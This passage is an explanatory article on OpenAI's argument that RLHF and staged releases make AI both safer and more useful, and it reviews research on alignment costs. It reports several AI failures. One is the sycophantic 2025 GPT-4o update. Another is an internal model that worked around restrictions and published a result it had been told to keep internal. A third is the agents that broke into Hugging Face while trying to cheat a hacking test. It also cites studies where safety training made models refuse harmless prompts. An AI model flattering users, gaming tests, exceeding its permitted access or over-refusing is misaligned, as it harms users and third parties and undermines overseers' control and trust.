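# OpenAI's case that RLHF and iterative deployment make AI both safer and more useful

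## What does OpenAI claim, and where did the claim come from?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined in 2023 as AI systems generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity. Since 2022 the company has argued that safety and usefulness largely advance together as AI develops toward AGI.

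OpenAI makes two claims. The first is that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers people prefer, makes the model both safer and more useful at low cost. The second is that releasing a series of increasingly capable models, and using lessons from each release to make the next one safer, is safer than building in private and releasing something powerful late. OpenAI calls this practice iterative deployment. A person can accept either claim and reject the other, since a laboratory could train every model on human feedback and never release one to the public, or release models in careful stages without any such training, roughly as OpenAI did in 2019 and 2020.

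Adoption connects the claims. Companies will voluntarily adopt a safety method if it costs little and customers like the result, and once the model is in use, they can use customers' requests to improve it. This happened with InstructGPT, the 2022 model on which the argument first rested. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe training it largely on requests that customers had typed into an earlier version.

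OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) makes both claims. It says that deployment taught OpenAI far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have, and that developers much preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3, even though OpenAI had built InstructGPT to make progress on long-term safety problems rather than to increase sales. OpenAI also warned that synergies between safety and usefulness "will not always occur", because a more powerful system may take longer to evaluate and align, and the delay costs money. A product can also suit its buyer and harm everyone else. OpenAI's example was fully automated copywriting, which is good for the people who publish the copy but bad for the general supply of information.

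A year later, in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI went further and called it a "false dichotomy" to talk about safety and capabilities separately, partly because its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Safety research may well need capable models, but that doesn't make every gain in capability a gain in safety. OpenAI itself added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to rise, which suggests that capability can advance faster than safety.

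### How RLHF works

A large language model starts as a base model, trained only to predict text. GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, wrote fluently but was hard to direct. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, told Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, that someone who asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might get back similar requests, such as one to explain the big bang to a six-year-old. That is a reasonable way to continue the text, but it isn't what the person wanted. Alignment means making an AI system act as people intend, and for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took that to mean being helpful, honest and harmless.

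Their method has three steps.

1. Demonstrations. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The result is the supervised model.
2. Rankings. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.
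3. Reinforcement learning. The supervised model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. No person rates anything in this step.

The reward model needs a rule for turning rankings into scores. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs (a ranking of nine contains 36), and for each pair the rule gives the probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other:

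$$P(\text{preferred beats other}) = \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. The difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who will win a game in much the same way.

Training then adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log P$ for each pair. If the reward model scores one answer 1 point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31 when the contractor preferred that answer and 1.31 when the contractor preferred the other, which leads to a larger correction. Only the gaps between scores affect the loss, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. The researchers therefore had to fix the zero point themselves, and they set it so that the contractors'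 demonstrations averaged 0.

The score predicts which answer a contractor would choose while following OpenAI's written instructions. An answer can score well because it is true and useful, or because it looks that way to someone who won't check.

For this reason the reinforcement learning step does not simply maximise the score. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the model earns

$$r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

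where $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ is the probability that the model now in training gives that answer, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the probability that the supervised model would have given it, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the difference counts. Take $\beta = 0.1$ for illustration. An answer that has become ten times as probable as it was under the supervised model loses about 0.23 points, so it had better be at least that much better.

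The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation. It was trained mostly on comparisons between answers from supervised models, so its scores are less reliable on text unlike those answers. Reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring answers, and without the penalty it will find ones that the reward model scores too highly. The penalty does not fully prevent this. When OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT, it admitted that the chatbot was often long-winded, and blamed both over-optimisation and trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough.

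The researchers can repeat the ranking and reinforcement steps, collecting new comparisons on the improved model each time. RLHF adds little knowledge to the model. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI said the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training.

OpenAI's claim about training implies that the alignment tax is small, or even negative. This tax is whatever performance, money, effort or time is lost by aligning a system. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argued that a high tax would discourage adoption. If alignment makes a model worse at something customers care about, they can switch to a competitor's model that is as capable and less aligned. Even a company with no competitors would have reason to hold back on alignment, because weaker models are worth less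 to buyers and delays mean lost sales. InstructGPT did incur a tax at first, scoring lower on some standard language tests, but Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back into the training.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

RLHF and gradual release grew up separately at OpenAI, and for several years had little to do with each other.

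Modern RLHF dates from June 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to teach machines tasks that a person can recognise when done well but can neither demonstrate nor write down as a formula. They tested their method on simulated robots and Atari games. A contractor watched two clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one, which took three to five seconds on average. About an hour of this was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, and the contractors judged less than 1% of what the machine did in training. Fresh feedback throughout training helped to stop the machine from exploiting flaws in the learned reward, the same problem that the penalty described above is meant to address.

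Gradual release began with GPT-2, a base model trained without human feedback. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* but declined to release it, fearing that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abuse. OpenAI released a much smaller version instead and called the decision an experiment. It said it was not sure the decision was right and that some other researchers could reproduce the work anyway. In May it settled on a staged release. The public got a version with 345 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while selected partners got larger ones, up to the full 1.5 billion. The pauses between stages were meant to give people time to study the effects. OpenAI released the full model that November, in *GPT-2 1.5B release*.

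In June 2020, OpenAI instead kept GPT-3 on its own computers and let approved customers use it through an application programming interface (API), through which their software sends text to the model and gets text back. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would help pay for research, the models were too large for most smaller firms to run, and the company could cut off a customer who misused the API but could not take back a model that people had already downloaded. The API thus served both safety and revenue, two years before OpenAI argued in general that the two go together.

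The two lines came together in InstructGPT. On 27 January 2022, after more than a year of testing with some API customers, OpenAI made it the default model for the API and said this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. The full paper followed in March, the same month as *Lessons learned*. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, trained with nearly the same method, and presented it as the latest step in its "iterative deployment of increasingly safe and useful AI systems". *Planning for AGI and Beyond* set out the long-term rationale for iterative deployment in February 2023, and *How we think about safety and alignment* restated the policy in 2025.

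Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been the argument's main public advocate. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), he called iterative deployment "one of our best decisions ever". Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported in September that he still leads the company. His view had not changed by November 2026, when *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), relayed a New York Times report of his remarks on OpenAI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. Altman treated the break-ins as lessons and said that facing reality is the only known way to make the technology safe.

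OpenAI co-founder John Schulman led the work on the reinforcement learning algorithm that InstructGPT uses, and he is listed first in the credits for ChatGPT. He left for the rival developer Anthropic in August 2024 and joined the start-up Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025.

Leike worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, when he co-wrote the 2017 paper. At OpenAI he helped to lead the InstructGPT project and later ran the Superalignment team with the co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The team studied how to control AI far more capable than people. Both men left in May 2024. Leike was one of the researchers who did most to establish the claim about training, but according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, he protested on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He too went to Anthropic.

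### What OpenAI now makes of GPT-2

OpenAI has since rejected the caution it showed in 2019, and its reasons for doing so are now part of its case for gradual release. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company wrote that it used to picture AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to transforming the world. In that view, today's systems are useful mainly as practice, and developers should treat them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI wrote that it had treated GPT-2 this way. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous, the current system is the best guide to the next, and so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

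Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes this history. He worked on the GPT-2 release, and his name comes first on both the May 2019 update and *Lessons learned*, so he is unlikely to oppose iterative deployment. Nolan reported his view that the GPT-2 release was an early case of iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. Brundage wrote that none of the caution rested on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly.

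The 2019 documents support Brundage. OpenAI's stated concerns at the time were disinformation, impersonation and spam, all of which people might have produced with GPT-2 as it was. In its May update, OpenAI described releasing a model, watching what happened, and then releasing a larger one. Altman has since come to agree with Brundage in part. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that nervousness about GPT-2 led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, which makes the episode the origin of the policy rather than a mistake the policy corrected. But he still called the nervousness "a misplaced worry".

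In a later comment to a US government agency, OpenAI said it had seen no significant misuse during GPT-2's staged release, which gave it the confidence to publish the full model. This is decent evidence that GPT-2 was fairly harmless. It is much weaker evidence that a few months of checking were a mistake, because nobody knew in February 2019 how harmful the model would be, and OpenAI found out by checking.

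Brundage is more concerned about the burden of proof. He reads the 2025 account as treating concerns as alarmist unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, which leaves the company free to keep shipping until then. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, similarly argues from the example of GPT-2 that when capabilities grow exponentially, a developer who waits for visible harm will act too late. Acting early enough, in his view, means sometimes looking silly over a model that turns out to be harmless.

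## Does training on human feedback make a model safer and more useful at once?

OpenAI's claim about training rests mainly on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF. The training made the model far more useful and more truthful, but it did little to reduce harmful output and made the model better at writing offensive text when asked. Later experiments suggest that safety and usefulness can rise together, but usually only when developers train for both.

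### What InstructGPT gained

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. The reinforcement learning step used 31,000 prompts, all from customers. In the main test, contractors compared models' answers on prompts from customers whose requests the researchers had kept out of training.

The contractors preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time. Part of that gap came from GPT-3 being hard to prompt, so two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the prompt, with worked examples, that best got it to follow instructions. InstructGPT still won 71% of the time against GPT-3 with the better of the two prompts.

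The contractors were grading a model trained to please them, so the researchers hired a second group who had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The results also held on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Neither check solves the problem that the contractors had to guess what each customer wanted.

InstructGPT was more truthful too. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often. (The smallest InstructGPT was an exception, and did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.)

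### Where InstructGPT was no safer

The results on toxicity depend on what the user asks for. Ouyang and colleagues had the models complete sentences under three different instructions, and an automatic tool scored the toxicity of each completion. These are the average scores for the largest models, where lower is better:

| Instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
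| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.400 |

When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. With no instruction the advantage disappeared, and when told to be offensive, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. This is roughly what you'd expect from a model that has learned to follow instructions.

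Bias did not improve either. The researchers measured it by checking how strongly the model favoured one of two sentences that differ in a single detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". By this measure, InstructGPT was about as biased as GPT-3, and it became more biased when the researchers instructed it to be respectful.

The contractors' instructions explain much of this. When producing the training data, contractors were told to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but in the final evaluation they were told to do the reverse. The reward model therefore learned different priorities from the ones the researchers used to grade InstructGPT. The researchers chose this approach because teaching a model when to refuse raised design questions that they left for later, and they wrote that obeying harmful instructions was perhaps the model's greatest limitation.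 Since they hardly tried to make InstructGPT harmless, it is weak evidence about whether RLHF can do so, but better evidence that making a model helpful doesn't automatically make it harmless.

Pleasing users does not always serve them. According to the forum post *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings made a 2025 update to GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI had to withdraw it.

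### The tax on benchmarks

RLHF also made GPT-3 worse at some tasks. The table gives the largest models' scores on four standard tests, with no worked examples in the prompt. In DROP, the model answers questions by counting or comparing numbers in a passage. In SQuADv2, it answers questions about a passage that may not contain the answer. In HellaSwag, it chooses the most sensible continuation of a story.

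| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| SQuADv2 | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

To win back the losses, Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to the quantity that reinforcement learning maximises, alongside the reward and the $\beta$ penalty:

$$\gamma \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_{\text{RL}}(x)\big]$$

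Here $x$ is a passage from GPT-3's original training text, and the term grows as the model gets better at predicting such passages. At each update the model learns from both the reward model and ordinary text. The coefficient $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two, and 27.8 worked for all three model sizes.

The researchers also tried a simpler fix, raising $\beta$ to keep the model closer to its starting point. Even at 100 times the usual value, the scores on DROP and SQuADv2 did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. This is plausibly because the $\beta$ penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, so it doesn't protect skills those prompts rarely require.

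The mixture restored most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation, and InstructGPT ended up ahead of GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It restored very little on DROP, but reinforcement learning may not be the cause, because a supervised model trained without it scored only 15.8. When the researchers put worked examples in the prompt, the remaining gaps shrank to about two points on DROP, three on translation and nothing on SQuADv2.

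This tax probably didn't matter much to OpenAI's customers at the time. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of what they used the models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A model could therefore score lower on DROP and still be much better for most paying customers.

By GPT-4, RLHF no longer lowered exam scores much. OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report (2023) gives average scores on multiple-choice exam questions of 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. But RLHF made the model's calibration worse. The average gap between the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers and how often they were right grew from about 0.7 percentage points to about 7.4. The model lost honesty as well as performance, because users could no longer rely on its stated confidence.

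### Three ways to pay for alignment

The final training run for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine doing a million billion calculations a second), or 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike guessed that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. His figure is higher because it included researchers' time, contractors' pay and the writing of new software. He added that most of this cost doesn't depend on the size of the model, though in practice companies probably spend more on aligning larger models because their higher development cost justifies the effort.

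Leike called this the development tax and distinguished two others. One is the time-to-deployment tax, the delay while developers align a finished base model. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, and by the time he wrote, OpenAI could align a model in about three by reusing data and code. He warned that the speedup wouldn't last, because models whose work people struggle to check will need new methods.

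The third is the performance tax, any loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. Leike proposed measuring it by how much extra computing power the aligned model needs to do equally well. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. He also gave the example of a model that has to write four answers on 10% of tasks. He put the tax at 40%, but it should be 30%, because the model writes only three extra answers on those tasks, which raises total compute from 1 to $0.9 + 0.1 \times 4 = 1.3$.

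Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since API customers can easily switch to a cheaper rival. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though he noted that the products differed in other ways. He thought a model needing 10 or even 100 times the compute might be acceptable for a laboratory's own alignment research, where it would not risk losing customers this way.

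A performance tax can also be negative, meaning that alignment training makes the model more useful. Base models are so hard to direct that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, and Leike expected that they would still prefer it even if OpenAI spent a lot of extra compute on the base model's answers. He noted that this comparison left out content restrictions. Refusing legitimate requests is a performance tax, but the preference figures for InstructGPT couldn't show it because OpenAI had not trained the model to refuse.

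### How closely did OpenAI's leaders tie alignment to capability?

OpenAI's February 2023 essay called the separation of safety and capabilities a false dichotomy and described the two as "correlated in many ways". Altman discussed the link at more length in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Sam Altman* (2023), an interview published on 25 March. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, he said that RLHF makes a model more useful with remarkably little data. He attributed the gain to the model being easier to use, "even if the base capability was there before". He also said that better alignment techniques lead to better capabilities and vice versa, but that OpenAI had not discovered how to align a super-powerful system.

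The remark about ease of use fits the evidence best. RLHF hardly changed GPT-4's exam scores, so it mostly made existing abilities easier to use. The remark also shows that alignment and usefulness are partly linked by definition. If alignment includes being helpful, a more aligned model will almost automatically be more useful. The harder question is whether honesty and harmlessness improve as well.

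Schulman's job at OpenAI covered both safety and usefulness. When Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in May 2024, he led the post-training team, which did the training that turns a base model into a product. The commentary *On Dwarkesh’s Podcast with OpenAI’s John Schulman* described the work as getting current models to do what OpenAI wanted, with techniques that Leike did not expect to work on much more capable models.

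### Recent measurements of the tax

Since 2025, researchers have looked for the tax mainly in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Many of these studies fine-tune models on examples of good refusals instead of using RLHF, so they test safety training in general.

Early results showed that safety training could make a reasoning model much less accurate. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took a model with 32 billion parameters that averaged 63.4% on hard maths and science tests and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful prompts. They trained it on 1,000 blunt refusals, each with a short, fixed chain of thought. Harmful answers fell to 0.8%, but accuracy fell to 32.5%, lower than before the model was trained to reason. When they used refusals with long chains of thought instead, accuracy fell only to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful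 answers to 30.8% of the prompts.

Much of this tax seems to come from the training data. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that a model loses its ability to reason when it has to imitate text unlike its own. They trained a smaller model on the same kind of blunt refusals, and its accuracy fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. When the model rewrote the refusals in its own words before training, its accuracy was 48.7%, and the share of safe answers fell only from 99.5% to 96.3%. Rewriting helped much less with another dataset, where it raised accuracy from 40.7% to 44.1%.

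Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR$^2$*, went after the conflict directly. Each training step yields two gradients, $g_s$ and $g_r$, which here are directions for changing the model's parameters to improve safety and reasoning respectively. If the two conflict, the method removes the part of the safety update that would harm reasoning:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\ \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\; g_r$$

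When the safety and reasoning directions agree, their inner product $\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$ is positive and the safety update stays the same. Suppose instead that reasoning improves along $(1, 0)$ and safety along $(-1, 2)$. The corrected safety update is then $(0, 2)$, which still improves safety and does not affect reasoning, at least for small steps.

Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score from 44.0 to 92.8 and lowered its general ability score from 65.5 to 64.8. Sun and colleagues describe this as effectively eliminating the safety tax, but they define the tax as lost reasoning ability, which leaves out the usefulness lost when a model refuses harmless requests. The same version of the model refused 47.7% of harmless prompts that merely looked suspicious, up from 4.7% before training. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced false refusals to 22.3%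 but made the model slightly less safe.

*The Alignment Veto* (2025) found a similar pattern in 26 models answering questions about culture. Refusals of sensitive questions tended to increase with alignment training, but the answers the models did give were no less accurate. The models still had the knowledge, but users couldn't always get it from them.

Training on human preferences can still reduce a model's general ability. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026), training Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on a full set of preference data raised its alignment score from 61.6 to 65.4 but lowered its general score from 76.9 to 71.5. Training on a random selection of the data kept most of the alignment gain (64.8) with less than half the loss in general score (74.8), so using all the data can reduce ability further for little extra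 alignment.

The best recent evidence for OpenAI's view comes from its own researchers. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with invented but realistic conversations. They rewarded answers for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and compared the result with a model given the same amount of ordinary training. The new model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and benefit to users, and significantly worse on three. Across all 53, it scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher. It also improved at ordinary work, with its score rising from 71.5% to 76.2% on graduate-level science questions and from 23.4% to 30.5% on realistic software tasks.

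One control in the study counts against the simplest version of OpenAI's argument. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement on any of the tests they chose for the comparison. Rewarding safe behaviour improved safety, but rewarding usefulness alone did not. InstructGPT's toxicity scores support much the same conclusion.

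One drawback of the improvement was a small rise in refusals, from 1.5% to 2.7% of everyday chats. On questions that both models answered, the new model still did better in 19 of 20 tests, so refusals don't explain the gains.

Because the results vary so much, making a model safer probably doesn't reduce its usefulness by a fixed amount. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defined the safety tax as an inevitable loss and reported that existing remedies reduced it without removing it. That was a fair reading of the early studies, but the OpenAI experiment is a counterexample. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, gives the better advice to measure safety and usefulness together without assuming a loss.

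### Good on average, but brittle

A model can score well on average in all these tests and still behave badly in a situation that its training never covered. Ouyang and colleagues found some encouraging evidence on this point, since InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, even though over 96% of their data was in English.

OpenAI's chief scientist has since been more guarded. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that developers now usually use an AI to judge whether a model's actions fit a set of preferences or written principles, and reward the model accordingly. He considers this very effective in the average case and a core part of how companies make AI assistants, but he calls it brittle because it depends on which situations the training covers and how well the model generalises from them.

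His example was the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation. The agents followed one rule from their training and did not try to manipulate people, but they went far outside their task, against the spirit of values OpenAI had taught them in other settings.

Pachocki agrees with the older claim that alignment and capability are intertwined, and cites RLHF as a prime example of progress on both. But he warns that progress on alignment that generalises may not outpace progress in intelligence by enough.

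## Does releasing models step by step make AI safer?

People using OpenAI's models have repeatedly exposed faults that the company's tests missed. But the clearest success came from a small internal trial, which is weak evidence that releasing a model to hundreds of millions of people makes AI safer.

### What the argument needs

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, OpenAI argued that it is very hard to plan for advanced AI without real-world experience, because most expert predictions had been wrong. The company preferred a "tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". It said gradual release would also give people time to experience the benefits and drawbacks, and give governments time to write rules while the stakes were fairly low. OpenAI also expected that developers who made their mistakes with weaker systems would face fewer "one shot to get it right" situations, in which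 the first serious error can't be corrected.

The argument also depends on OpenAI's premise, stated in 2025, that AI progress is continuous. OpenAI called the release of ChatGPT a "Rorschach test" for the field. People who expected continuous progress saw it as a chance to learn, while those who expected a sudden jump saw it as a setback for safety.

Step-by-step release needs more than continuous progress to make AI safer. Use has to reveal failures that tests miss, and the developer has to be able to undo them. The lessons have to carry over to stronger models. OpenAI and society also have to learn as fast as the models improve, which they could fail to do even if capability rises smoothly. OpenAI acknowledged this risk in its 2023 essay, warning that AI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes surprisingly quickly. It said a slower takeoff would be easier to make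 safe.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview and said it wanted users' feedback. It trained the chatbot by applying InstructGPT's method to conversation. Human trainers wrote dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data.

In the launch post, OpenAI said that lessons from GPT-3 and Codex, its code-writing model, had shaped the safeguards, and that RLHF in particular had substantially reduced harmful and untruthful answers. For example, when a user asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015, InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506. This is only one example, and OpenAI gave no figures for the improvement.

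OpenAI also listed known faults, such as plausible but wrong answers, and explained why RLHF had not removed them. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. The trainers' demonstrations reflected their own knowledge, which could differ from the model's. The company asked users to report harmful answers, especially those from ordinary use, and offered contest prizes of up to $500 in API credits.

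Demand for ChatGPT soon after its release surprised OpenAI's own staff. Willison (2025) recalls that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, told Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it." According to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025), the chatbot soon set records as the fastest-growing technology product in history.

So a developer can learn something from a release that its own staff missed, although in this case OpenAI learned about demand rather than danger. OpenAI could have switched ChatGPT off if it had proved harmful, but that would not have reversed the public's interest or the reaction of OpenAI's rivals.

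### The flattering update of April 2025

By April 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher credited on ChatGPT, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky. "I don't think we understand all the ways it can go wrong", he wrote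 in a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no release test measured it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the users' response was positive, and later said this was "the wrong call".

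The trial with users was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures of success included thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had also just trained the model to earn. If users rate flattery highly, a flattering model will tend to do well in such a trial.

OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly. By Sunday it saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty model was gone within about five days, but removing it could not undo anything people had done on its advice.

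OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when it could not measure the problem precisely. It also planned an opt-in early trial and promised to announce even subtle updates.

OpenAI also learned from the episode that many users had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. In 2023 the company had said that gradual release would let society and AI "co-evolve". This change was an example, and it created a risk that OpenAI's release tests did not yet cover. OpenAI could hardly have learned about the change in the laboratory, but it could have learned to listen to its expert testers without releasing the update.

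### A model that OpenAI paused in-house

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more careful trial of a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave the model to a limited number of its own staff and monitored what it did.

The model took unwanted actions that the existing tests had not caught, and it sometimes worked around restrictions where earlier models would have stopped. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this one to remember them better. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to a result the user would never have approved. The monitor can pause the work and alert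 the user.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

OpenAI said the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". This is persuasive as a case for limited trials, because the trial revealed failures that tests had missed, few people were exposed to them, and OpenAI tried out its fixes before resuming.

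Even so, OpenAI could not undo everything the model did. In one case the model published a result on a public website after OpenAI had told it to report only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen it and used the idea in their own work. The result was a better way to train a small language model, so publishing it did no obvious harm, but a dangerous result would have been just as hard to recall.

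### The Hugging Face break-in

The day after publishing that account, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face while looking for a way to cheat on an internal test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published five days earlier, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the platform's public models or datasets.

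The main model involved was built for internal research, and OpenAI never meant to release it. Keeping a model private therefore doesn't guarantee that the public is safe from it. This weakens the argument that long private development is the safe alternative, though it doesn't show that a public release would have been any safer.

The break-in also shows that a company can fail to apply what it has learned. OpenAI had left off the safeguards from its long-running model to measure the models' full hacking ability. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the test lacked the protections OpenAI gives customers. When the company later tested the models with ChatGPT's usual setup, their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. OpenAI also concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before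 the breach.

One team had also noticed related misbehaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a security problem in early July did not grasp its significance. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, about a week after the models got into Hugging Face and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and paused some of its training. It now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an outside review, which found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The review's agreed scope did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were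 effective.

METR, an independent AI evaluator that took part in that review, wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers. Without such records, companies may repeat the same accident several times before anyone learns from it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

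Hugging Face detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew the lesson that every defender needs access to such tools. The incident supports giving them to defenders, but a company can do that without releasing a model to everyone. OpenAI, for example, responded by admitting Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved security teams special access.

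### From a small trial to millions of users

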